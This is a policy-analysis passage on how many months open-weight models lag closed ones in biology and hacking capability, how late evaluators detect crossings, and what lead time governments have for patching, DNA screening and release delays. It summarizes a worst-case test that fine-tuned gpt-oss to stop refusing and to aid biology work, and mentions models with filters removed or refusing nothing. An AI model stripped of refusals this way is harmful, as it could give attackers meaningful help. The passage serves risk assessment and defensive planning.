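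### The first serious test of an open model

OpenAI examined the biological risk of its open gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it to answer biology questions and use a web browser.

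On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that task. On four SecureBio tests, including the VCT, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

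OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the open-model lag was about four months by SecureBio's tests. By OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss had mostly not caught up with o3.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. Part of the case was that it was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. But o3 had also matched the top team of virologists, a result that the median expert in the forecasting study associated with five times the risk. An open model as good as o3 could therefore fall below OpenAI's threshold even though its abilities would alarm the experts.

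The other part of the case was that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. On most of the tests, an existing open model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the existing models the extra training they gave gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make those models. That strengthens the argument that gpt-oss added little, but it also means open models in general were closer to the threshold than their scores suggested.

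### Where open models stand in 2026

There is much less public evidence about open models in biology than in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a biology test, but the test measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did and fewer than other Chinese models. The assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published in July covers hacking.

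CAISI ran a general science test that covers biology, physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each plus or minus about three points, so the gap is small and uncertain. *BioAgent Bench* (January 2026) tested whether models could carry out whole analyses in computer-based biology. It reports that the best open models often produced a workable procedure but failed more often than closed ones to deliver the requested result. Neither test measures how much models help with weapons.

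SecureBio probably has the scores needed to measure how far open models trail in biology. It compared GPT-5.5 with leading open models, and its dashboard covers nine companies over more than three years. But its published accounts of this work give no figure for the lag, and there is no known public estimate for biology like those AISI and Epoch AI produced for hacking.

General ability gives a rough indication of when open models reached ChatGPT Agent's level in biology. CAISI found GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, five months after ChatGPT Agent. If biology keeps pace with general ability, an open model had passed ChatGPT Agent's level by June 2026. If OpenAI was right about gpt-oss, that model had not reached it in August 2025. On those assumptions, open models took between one and 11 months to reach the level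 at which OpenAI first took precautions. That range is too wide to show whether open models lag more or less in biology than in hacking, where AISI put the lag at four to seven months.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that a shortage of biological data will widen the gap between open and proprietary systems. But OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had the full amount. This suggests that an open developer can give a model much of the relevant knowledge just by improving it in general.

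The lag would be hard to measure precisely even with a good comparison. OpenAI's best VCT score rose by 8.2 points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5, so a lag of four to seven months would amount to only three to five points. Differences in how testers run the VCT could easily hide a gap that small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a version with 279 questions and uses only the 107 that don't need an image.

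### Do high scores mean real help?

All these dates depend on a test score being a good sign of danger. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* takes the VCT result seriously, arguing that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had such skills, and that the chance of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if hundreds of millions could get them from a chatbot. Sceptics reply that troubleshooting advice is only useful to someone who can do the work. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found the research on AI and biological risk immature and often speculative.

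The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that represent steps in making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

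Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the simplest of the three tasks to follow step by step, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

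The trial shows that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It can't rule out a smaller effect on the full sequence, because only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed it. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed it, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant, yet a doubling would matter for a threshold defined as "meaningful help".

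Participants' experience helps explain why high scores didn't lead to more success. In a VCT question, someone who understands the experiment has already described it clearly, but a novice has to notice which details matter and describe them to the model. The models also gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants using AI thought it had helped them less than they had in week two, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

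SecureBio's talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, by contrast, reports that its team checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories and found that they worked. This is consistent with the trial, because a protocol can be sound and still be too hard for a beginner. It suggests that test scores are a better guide to how much models help trained people than beginners. In a June 2026 test, SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive work, although the experts still had to supply judgement (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). But the threshold that led Anthropic and OpenAI to act concerns people with only basic training. *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of that year's work (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), still treats the link between scores and real-world risk as an open question.

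### Forecasters erred in the opposite direction

Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
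| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a test, but they also expected models to give far more practical help than the trial found. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off. Part of their error was that they overestimated how well novices would do without AI, expecting 30% to succeed with the internet alone. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

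A government therefore can't correct for the first error by moving every biological forecast several years earlier, because that would have improved the forecast of the test score but worsened the forecast of real help.

After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of participants using AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are close to the 2025 result and may be an overcorrection, because the best VCT scores have risen by about ten points since o3 and newer models can carry out longer tasks. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

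## How late do evaluators learn that an open model has crossed?

Hacking ability is easier to check than help with biology, but evaluators still usually get their results after the model is released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so anyone could download the model for a month before the US government reported how well it could hack.

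### From weights to a published finding

For an open model, the detection delay starts when the weights become public. The table gives a range where that day is uncertain.

| Model | Weights public | Who assessed it | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
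| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | At most a month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2 October 2026 | 108 days |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | About 4 days early |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August to 6 September 2026 | CAISI | 17 September 2026 | 11–20 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August to 6 September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | 29 September 2026 | 23–32 days |
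| GLM-5.3 | 28 August to 6 September 2026 | Irregular | By 29 October 2026 | 53–62 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August to 6 September 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October 2026 | 54–63 days |

The 253 days for DeepSeek-R1 probably reflect a late start more than slow testing, since CAISI was following an instruction in a White House plan to evaluate leading Chinese models. Since late 2025, CAISI has taken between 11 and 36 days when it had to wait for the weights. AISI was about as fast with GLM-5.2, since the newsletter Import AI (2026) summarised its analysis on 20 July. Private companies can be faster still. Graphistry and Semgrep had both tested GLM-5.2 by 25 June, according to Axios.

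Running the tests takes little of this time. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's institute recorded 74 hours and 28 minutes of running time for GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks of ExploitBench, which tests how well models can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The rest of the two months presumably went on setting up, checking results and writing them up.

Kimi K3 is the exception because Moonshot offered it through an interface on 16 July, before publishing the weights. The technology news site TechInformed later confirmed that the weights had followed. In this early assessment, UK AISI and CAISI had to base their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. Z.ai also left two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights, but none of the outside assessments in the table appeared during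 that time.

A slow assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. On 2 October, Japan's institute reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent. That was a fair description of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for at least 26 days.

Delays are longer in biology. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial with novices about six months or more after the models they tested were released.

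### A first test that ranked the models wrongly

When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16. GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80, so the newer model looked much weaker. Its score was low because models in this test have to submit their attack code to a scoring tool, and the logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the tool on 32 of the 41 tasks.

The institute then changed three settings at once. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept that reasoning in the model's working text, and stated that reasoning mode was on. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 under the same settings. GLM-5.3 now reached the most advanced stage of attack on eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Opus 4.8. The institute couldn't say which of the three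 settings had mattered most.

GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% of the maximum with the faulty settings and 52.1% with the corrected ones. CAISI gave it three attempts at each task, kept the best, and got about 61%. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on the same benchmark. The same GLM-5.3 weights were therefore far behind Mythos Preview, slightly behind it or slightly ahead, depending on the set-up. The last comparison is rough because CAISI may have counted attempts differently for the two models.

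The Japanese testers caught the fault because the result was absurd. If the fault had lowered GLM-5.3's score by a third, the result would have been believable, and they might well have published it. CAISI guards against such faults by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores. For GLM-5.2 it used science and mathematics questions, which would expose a badly installed model but probably not a fault in what the model retains between steps of a long task. CAISI also follows the developer's advice on preserving the model's reasoning, which guards against that kind of fault more directly.

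### Ability that a sound test can miss

Even a faultless test measures only the capabilities that testers manage to elicit. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also left the model's refusal training in place. This made no difference on ten ExploitBench tasks, where GLM-5.2 never refused, but it could affect results in biology, where the model refuses some requests.

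Limits on tokens also lower scores. AISI thinks recent models would do better in its simulated networks if they were allowed more than 100 million tokens. The cap affects estimates of danger more than estimates of the lag between open and closed models, because it applies to both. When AISI raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

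But attempts with the same token limit can differ widely in price. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek's model. Many of those would fail in the same way, so the extra attempts help less than their number suggests, but a test that compares the models attempt for attempt ignores this advantage.

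#### Turning a gain into months

CAISI's method offers a rough way to express a higher score as months of progress. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is again an S-curve. CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. For tasks of equal difficulty,

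points gained = 400 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

where the odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4-Pro at 800 points and found it similar to GPT-5. GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scored 1,260. Closed models therefore gained about 54 points a month. The months in the table are this report's own calculations at that rate, using scores from CAISI for DeepSeek and from Japan's institute and CAISI for GLM.

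| Change | Score before | Score after | Points gained | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 to its May 2025 version, Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% | 175 | 3.2 |
| The same, SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 149 | 2.8 |
| The same, CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 75 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | 21.0% | 52.1% | 245 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.3, one attempt to best of three, ExploitBench | 52.1% | 61% | 65 | 1.2 |

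The later version of DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after the first, under almost the same name. A test of the January weights would have been out of date by one to three months of progress by June. Closed models also change this way, as Mythos Preview did.

GLM-5.3 is the more worrying case. Because all its gains came from further training, anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough computing power and a good supply of practice tasks could have produced much of its new ability. Few attackers have all three, so Z.ai's gain is better read as an upper limit on what outsiders could add in ten weeks. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous suggests that outsiders may add much less.

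The 4.5-month figure is probably too high. CAISI found both GLM models about four months behind closed ones, which implies a gain of only about two and a half months. Closed models were improving unusually fast at hacking that spring, so a month of progress added more points in hacking than in the general average.

### Scores that exaggerate

Evaluators can also declare a crossing too early, and that error can be just as large. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was level with closed models released about two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own benchmarks before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and estimated the lag at about eight months. A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have declared a general threshold crossed six months too soon. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a private CAISI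 test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

Memorised code can also inflate hacking scores. But Pogorelec notes that in some of GLM-5.3's successful runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made.

The test environments are also easier than real targets. ExploitBench gives the model both the flawed software and the patch that fixes it. It also runs the JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that a real browser puts around it, so a model that takes control of the engine has not broken into the browser. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and contains a deliberate route to the goal. When Kimi K3 completed it once, UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems that it already had access to.

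These simplifications affect closed and open models alike, so they distort estimates of the lag between the two less than estimates of when models become dangerous in practice. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should eventually show how far off those dates are.

### When the tests run out

A test stops measuring progress once models solve nearly everything in it. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks, but a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.

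Under CAISI's formula, test scores measure ability less precisely as they approach 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 70 points, or 1.3 months at the rate above, while a rise from 89% to 99% corresponds to 435 points, or eight months. A score of 100% puts no upper limit on ability. On three mathematics tests, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at between 95% and 99% and Mythos Preview at between 95% and 100%, so a tester who had only these results would have concluded that the open model had caught up. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

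Hazard thresholds make this worse because they usually lie near the limit of what testers can measure. As models approach a threshold, forecasters can no longer read the trend and lose their most informative data points. Harder tests can measure the newer models, but they restore the trend only if testers also run them on older models.

Closed models reach a test's ceiling first, so testers can use the months before open models catch up to build a harder one. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for example, appeared in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A ceiling is therefore more likely to delay testers in discovering that a closed model has crossed a threshold than that an open model has.

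### From lag to usable lead time

Suppose a government begins to act when it knows that a closed model has crossed a hacking threshold, and wants to finish deciding before an open model crosses it too. The table shows the lag minus each delay, in months.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-model lag | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Minus time to confirm the closed crossing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus open ability that tests missed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
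| Minus time to decide | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Usable lead time** | **−4** | **1.5** | **6** |

The lag is AISI's range for recent models, and Barry's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 falls at its upper end. Confirmation takes no time if evaluators test the closed model before release, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. CAISI needs about one month for an open model, and Irregular and Japan's institute took two months for GLM-5.3. The allowance for missed ability is a judgement based on the gains from extra attempts and later versions. It covers only how much more testers underrate open models than closed ones, because equal errors cancel out. The decision times are assumptions, and the longest is four months, for the invented government in the first example.

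The low values are unlikely to all occur together, but one is enough to remove the margin. With everything else at its middle value, a decision that takes four months reduces the usable lead time from six weeks to minus two weeks, and a lag of four months instead of 5.5 reduces it to zero.

A government that waits for proof about the open model itself has no lag in which to test and decide. If testing takes one month and the decision takes two, it acts three months after the weights became public. If they take two and four months, it acts after six. Testing through an interface before release, as with Kimi K3, removes most of the testing delay, but the government would still have had to decide in the four days before the weights were due.

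## How much lead time can policies rely on?

The value of a warning depends on how long the protective measure takes. Under the middle estimate, a government has about six weeks of usable lead time after a closed model crosses a hacking threshold. That is enough time to install an urgent software update but far too little to pass a law.

### How long protection takes

| Measure | Time | Start and end of the period |
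|---|---|---|
| Fixing a serious flaw in open-source software | 2 weeks on average | From the flaw to the patch |
| Installing patches for flaws that attackers already use | 43 days (median) | Until an organisation has fully patched the flaw |
| Widening Project Glasswing from about 50 to 200 organisations | 8 weeks | April to June 2026 |
| New patching deadlines for US government agencies | 180 days | June to December 2026 |
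| Vaccine against a new pathogen | 100 days (target), 326 days (Covid-19) | From recognising the threat (target) or publishing the virus's genetic sequence (Covid-19) |
| Independent audits of AI developers in Illinois | At least 17 months | From signing the law to the first year of audits |
| US rules on screening DNA orders | 29 months | From the president's order to full force |

#### Patches

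A patch protects a hospital only after someone reports the flaw, the software's maintainers write a fix and the hospital installs it. The two-week average comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and is for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. It probably includes only the flaws that maintainers had finished fixing, which were 75 of the 530 reported by 22 May. Several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

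The backlog has grown since then. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and maintainers had fixed 97, according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The number of unfixed reports rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the pace of those five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog.

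The real backlog is smaller because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check will be false alarms. Many reports are also less urgent than they first looked. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The pace of repair is also uncertain, because Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, found 421 fixes listed on Anthropic's dashboard but 202 in its detailed ledger.

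Companies that own the code they run can patch it much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Installing a patch takes longer than writing one. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises a yearly study of security breaches, which found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The data end in October 2025, before AI found flaws in large numbers. Two weeks to write a fix plus 43 days to install it comes to about eight weeks, which is already more than the usable lead time.

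Attackers also benefit from the organisations that are slowest to patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these flaws were still open four weeks after being added to the government's list, and that about 9% had no prospect of being closed. Abbasi's company, Qualys, sells the automated patching it recommends as the remedy, but it also supplied the study's data.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (a different body from CAISI) responded in June with a directive to government agencies. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The rule is more practical than it sounds, since CyberScoop reports that at one large agency it applied to only 1% of flaws, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Even so, agencies got 180 days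 to prepare, until 7 December 2026. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch.

#### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders Mythos Preview before attackers have anything similar. It began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The combined total of about 200 is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would eventually need such tools.

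In the same announcement, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview on some tests, was available to download about three months later. One model doesn't show that this forecast was wrong, but a hospital supplier that joined in June and planned for at least six months had only half that time before the first close competitor was released.

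#### DNA orders

Since 2010, the US government has encouraged DNA companies to screen their orders and customers (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). It first tied this screening to research funding under an executive order from October 2023.

In May 2025 a new president's order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the U.S. DNA screening rules. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House that it was still unclear whether they had done so. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it was 15 months late and won't be in full force until October 2027. Planners should estimate how long a measure will take from records like this one, not from official deadlines.

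Even when complete, the policy will also leave gaps. It binds only people and institutions that receive federal money for life-science research, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a company that does no screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt is concerned that the policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, and the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall is concerned that it leaves out DNA-making machines already in laboratories. NTI wants Congress to pass a law extending screening to every supplier, with binding rules within a year of passage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

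#### Vaccines and laws

CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine within 100 days of scientists recognising a new pandemic threat. A forecast of a model's abilities can't start that period sooner, but governments can use the advance warning to build factories and fund research into vaccines that work against many viruses, which takes years.

Illinois passed its AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The audits start in 2028. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, they will match what closed models could do when the governor signed the law well before the first audit.

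### When to start

Nobody can know the crossing date in advance, but a government can decide how large a risk of being late it will accept. It should start a measure when

P(crossing within *L*) > *p*

Here *L* is the preparation time, from deciding on a measure until it works, and *p* is the tolerance, the largest acceptable chance that an open model crosses the threshold before then.

The inverse Gaussian formula gives the chance that a threshold will be crossed before a measure is ready, for any forecast. If the measure takes a year and the volatility ratio is 0.76, as in the cost data, that chance reaches 10% when the trend line still puts the crossing about 26 months away. A government that tolerates at most a 10% risk therefore starts more than a year too late if it waits until the central forecast is one year away. This and the other figures derived from the rule are original calculations,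 not published results.

When a government should start a year-long measure depends on both the volatility and the tolerance. The table shows how many months before the central forecast of the crossing date the measure should start.

| Volatility ratio | Tolerance of 1 in 100 | Tolerance of 1 in 10 | Tolerance of 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (curve fitted to technology costs) | 26 | 20 | 17 |
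| 0.76 (straight line fitted to technology costs) | 35 | 26 | 20 |
| 1.0 (DNA sequencing) | 42 | 30 | 23 |

A government that tolerates a one-in-ten risk of a damaging wave of hacking might tolerate only a one-in-a-hundred risk of a pandemic. At the middle ratio, this lower tolerance brings the start forward by nine months.

If the forecast date stays the same, waiting one month past the starting point raises the chance of being late from 10% to 12%, and waiting six months raises it to 28%. But starting on time can mean acting too early. There is an even chance that the measure will be ready at least ten months before anyone needs it, and about an 18% chance that the crossing is more than three years away. That risk is easy to accept for better patching, which is useful anyway, but harder to accept for a ban.

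These figures assume that the forecaster knows the true rate of progress. Estimating it from five yearly changes adds only about a month to the warning needed. A break in the trend can cause a much larger error. In the worked example from AISI's data, the forecast starting from Sonnet 4.5 put the crossing 23 months away, so the rule would already have called for starting a measure that takes a year to complete. Mythos Preview arrived six months later, when the measure would have been half finished.

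The lag between closed and open models gives the government more time if the danger begins only when anyone can download the model. If the lag is a steady five and a half months, a measure that takes a year to prepare has to be ready five and a half months after a closed model crosses the threshold, and the government can wait to start until the forecast crossing for closed models is 17 months away. With a lag of two months, close to the 64 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it has to start when that crossing is 22 months away.

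### A forecast or a closed model's crossing?

A government can start preparing because of a forecast or because a closed model has crossed the threshold. The crossing is much better evidence because it shows that the ability exists. It also lets defenders study and use the ability themselves, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. But a government that waits for the crossing has only the usable part of the lag between closed and open models to prepare.

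The table compares the two triggers. The forecast column uses a one-in-ten tolerance and a ratio of 0.76. The last column assumes a month and a half of usable lead time, which is the middle estimate.

| Measure | Preparation time | Forecast trigger: start when the central forecast is | Closed-model trigger: ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing urgent patches | 43 days | 6 months away | Just in time |
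| New patching deadlines | 6 months | 16 months away | 4.5 months late |
| Rolling out DNA rules that officials have already written | 11 months | 24 months away | 9.5 months late |
| Audits under a new law | 17 months | 33 months away | 15.5 months late |
| DNA rules from the first order onwards | 29 months | 49 months away | 27.5 months late |

Measures that take only a few weeks can wait until a closed model crosses the threshold. A government can then warn operators, move the riskiest systems off the public internet, widen defenders' access to the best closed models and ask developers of open models to hold back their weights. It can also speed up the rollout of the most important patches if maintainers have already written them.

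Governments need a forecast for measures that take between about two months and two years, such as speeding up patching across a health service, replacing equipment that no longer receives updates, and rolling out rules that officials have already drafted. The forecast can be imprecise, because a government with a year of work ahead should start now or very soon whether the central date is 24 or 30 months away.

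Some measures take so long that no trigger is early enough. Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, the same month as the US order on DNA screening. For the screening rules to be in full force by then, officials working at the same speed would have had to start in December 2022. No forecast would have prompted them to start then, since even in 2025 most of the experts surveyed thought AI was years from matching the best virologists. These slow measures include DNA screening, vaccine research and disease monitoring, all of which also protect against threats unrelated to AI.

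The means of responding to a trigger also have to be in place beforehand. Evaluators need tests that models haven't seen and agreements that give them access before release. Officials need the authority to act and a list of actions they have already agreed on. Deciding in advance is especially valuable because it takes few resources. The six-week estimate already subtracts two months for a decision, so a government that has settled its response beforehand would have about three and a half months.

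### The case for preparing during the gap

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability until anyone can get it. It therefore includes both the warning from forecasts and the time open models take to catch up.

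Toner argues that keeping one fixed ability from terrorists is harder than following the most advanced AI, which a government can do by watching a few enormous computing centres. The cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling, so something that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Controls would have to reach ever smaller machines and ever more people, becoming more intrusive and less effective. Toner would rather use the time to strengthen defences, such as training for the operators of critical infrastructure, DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation, as a complement to limits on what AI can do.

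Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is to use those months well. Better defences also work whichever model an attacker has, whereas one cheaper training method could undo a system of restrictions.

A few months are too short for most of the measures on these lists. Toner accepts this and says the strategy could fail if progress is fast or if a new technique suddenly improves models already in circulation. Something close to the second case happened when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking, through further training alone. Citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, Toner judged that the buffer for that ability had already begun,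 but American DNA rules will not take full effect until long after that.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such delays occur because better defences need laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of these. They contrast this with restricting a handful of companies, which a president can do alone. This is a reason to doubt that governments will prepare in time, but late preparation is still useful. A measure that is ready ten months after an open model crosses a hazard threshold still prevents harm from then on, and the model will be around for years.

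### The case for delaying open releases

Delaying a model's release helps every defender, including those who have never heard of the model. Z.ai set a precedent by planning to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI had also postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing.

They propose a common standard for such decisions. Developers of more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before publishing the weights, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. According to Import AI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a US standards body that would review leading models for up to 30 days before release, with participation voluntary at first. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI goes further, saying in The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". SaferAI had found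 that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

A two-week delay would raise the usable lead time from about six weeks to eight, and a 30-day delay would raise it to ten or eleven. That is enough time to finish installing patches but makes little difference to slower measures. A one-year delay would leave about 13 months, enough to roll out DNA rules that officials had already written.

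To achieve a long delay, a policy would have to bind every capable developer, and the current American scheme doesn't attempt this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and apparently no open ones, and the leading open developers are Chinese in any case.

Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that restrictions would spread. To contain an ability, a government might have to license models, then control what researchers publish, and then do the same for the next technology. They cite American limits on encryption software, which courts and officials eventually rolled back. If those limits had lasted, they would have delayed online banking and shopping.

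This objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a delay with an end date. Toner supports limited delays because they lengthen the buffer, and finds that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want a delay of a year or two. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether a temporary limit would stay temporary. A law could address that by making each delay expire unless officials identify a defence they still need time to finish.

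### The case for keeping releases open

Supporters of open release argue that defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long done this at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They became standard tools for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

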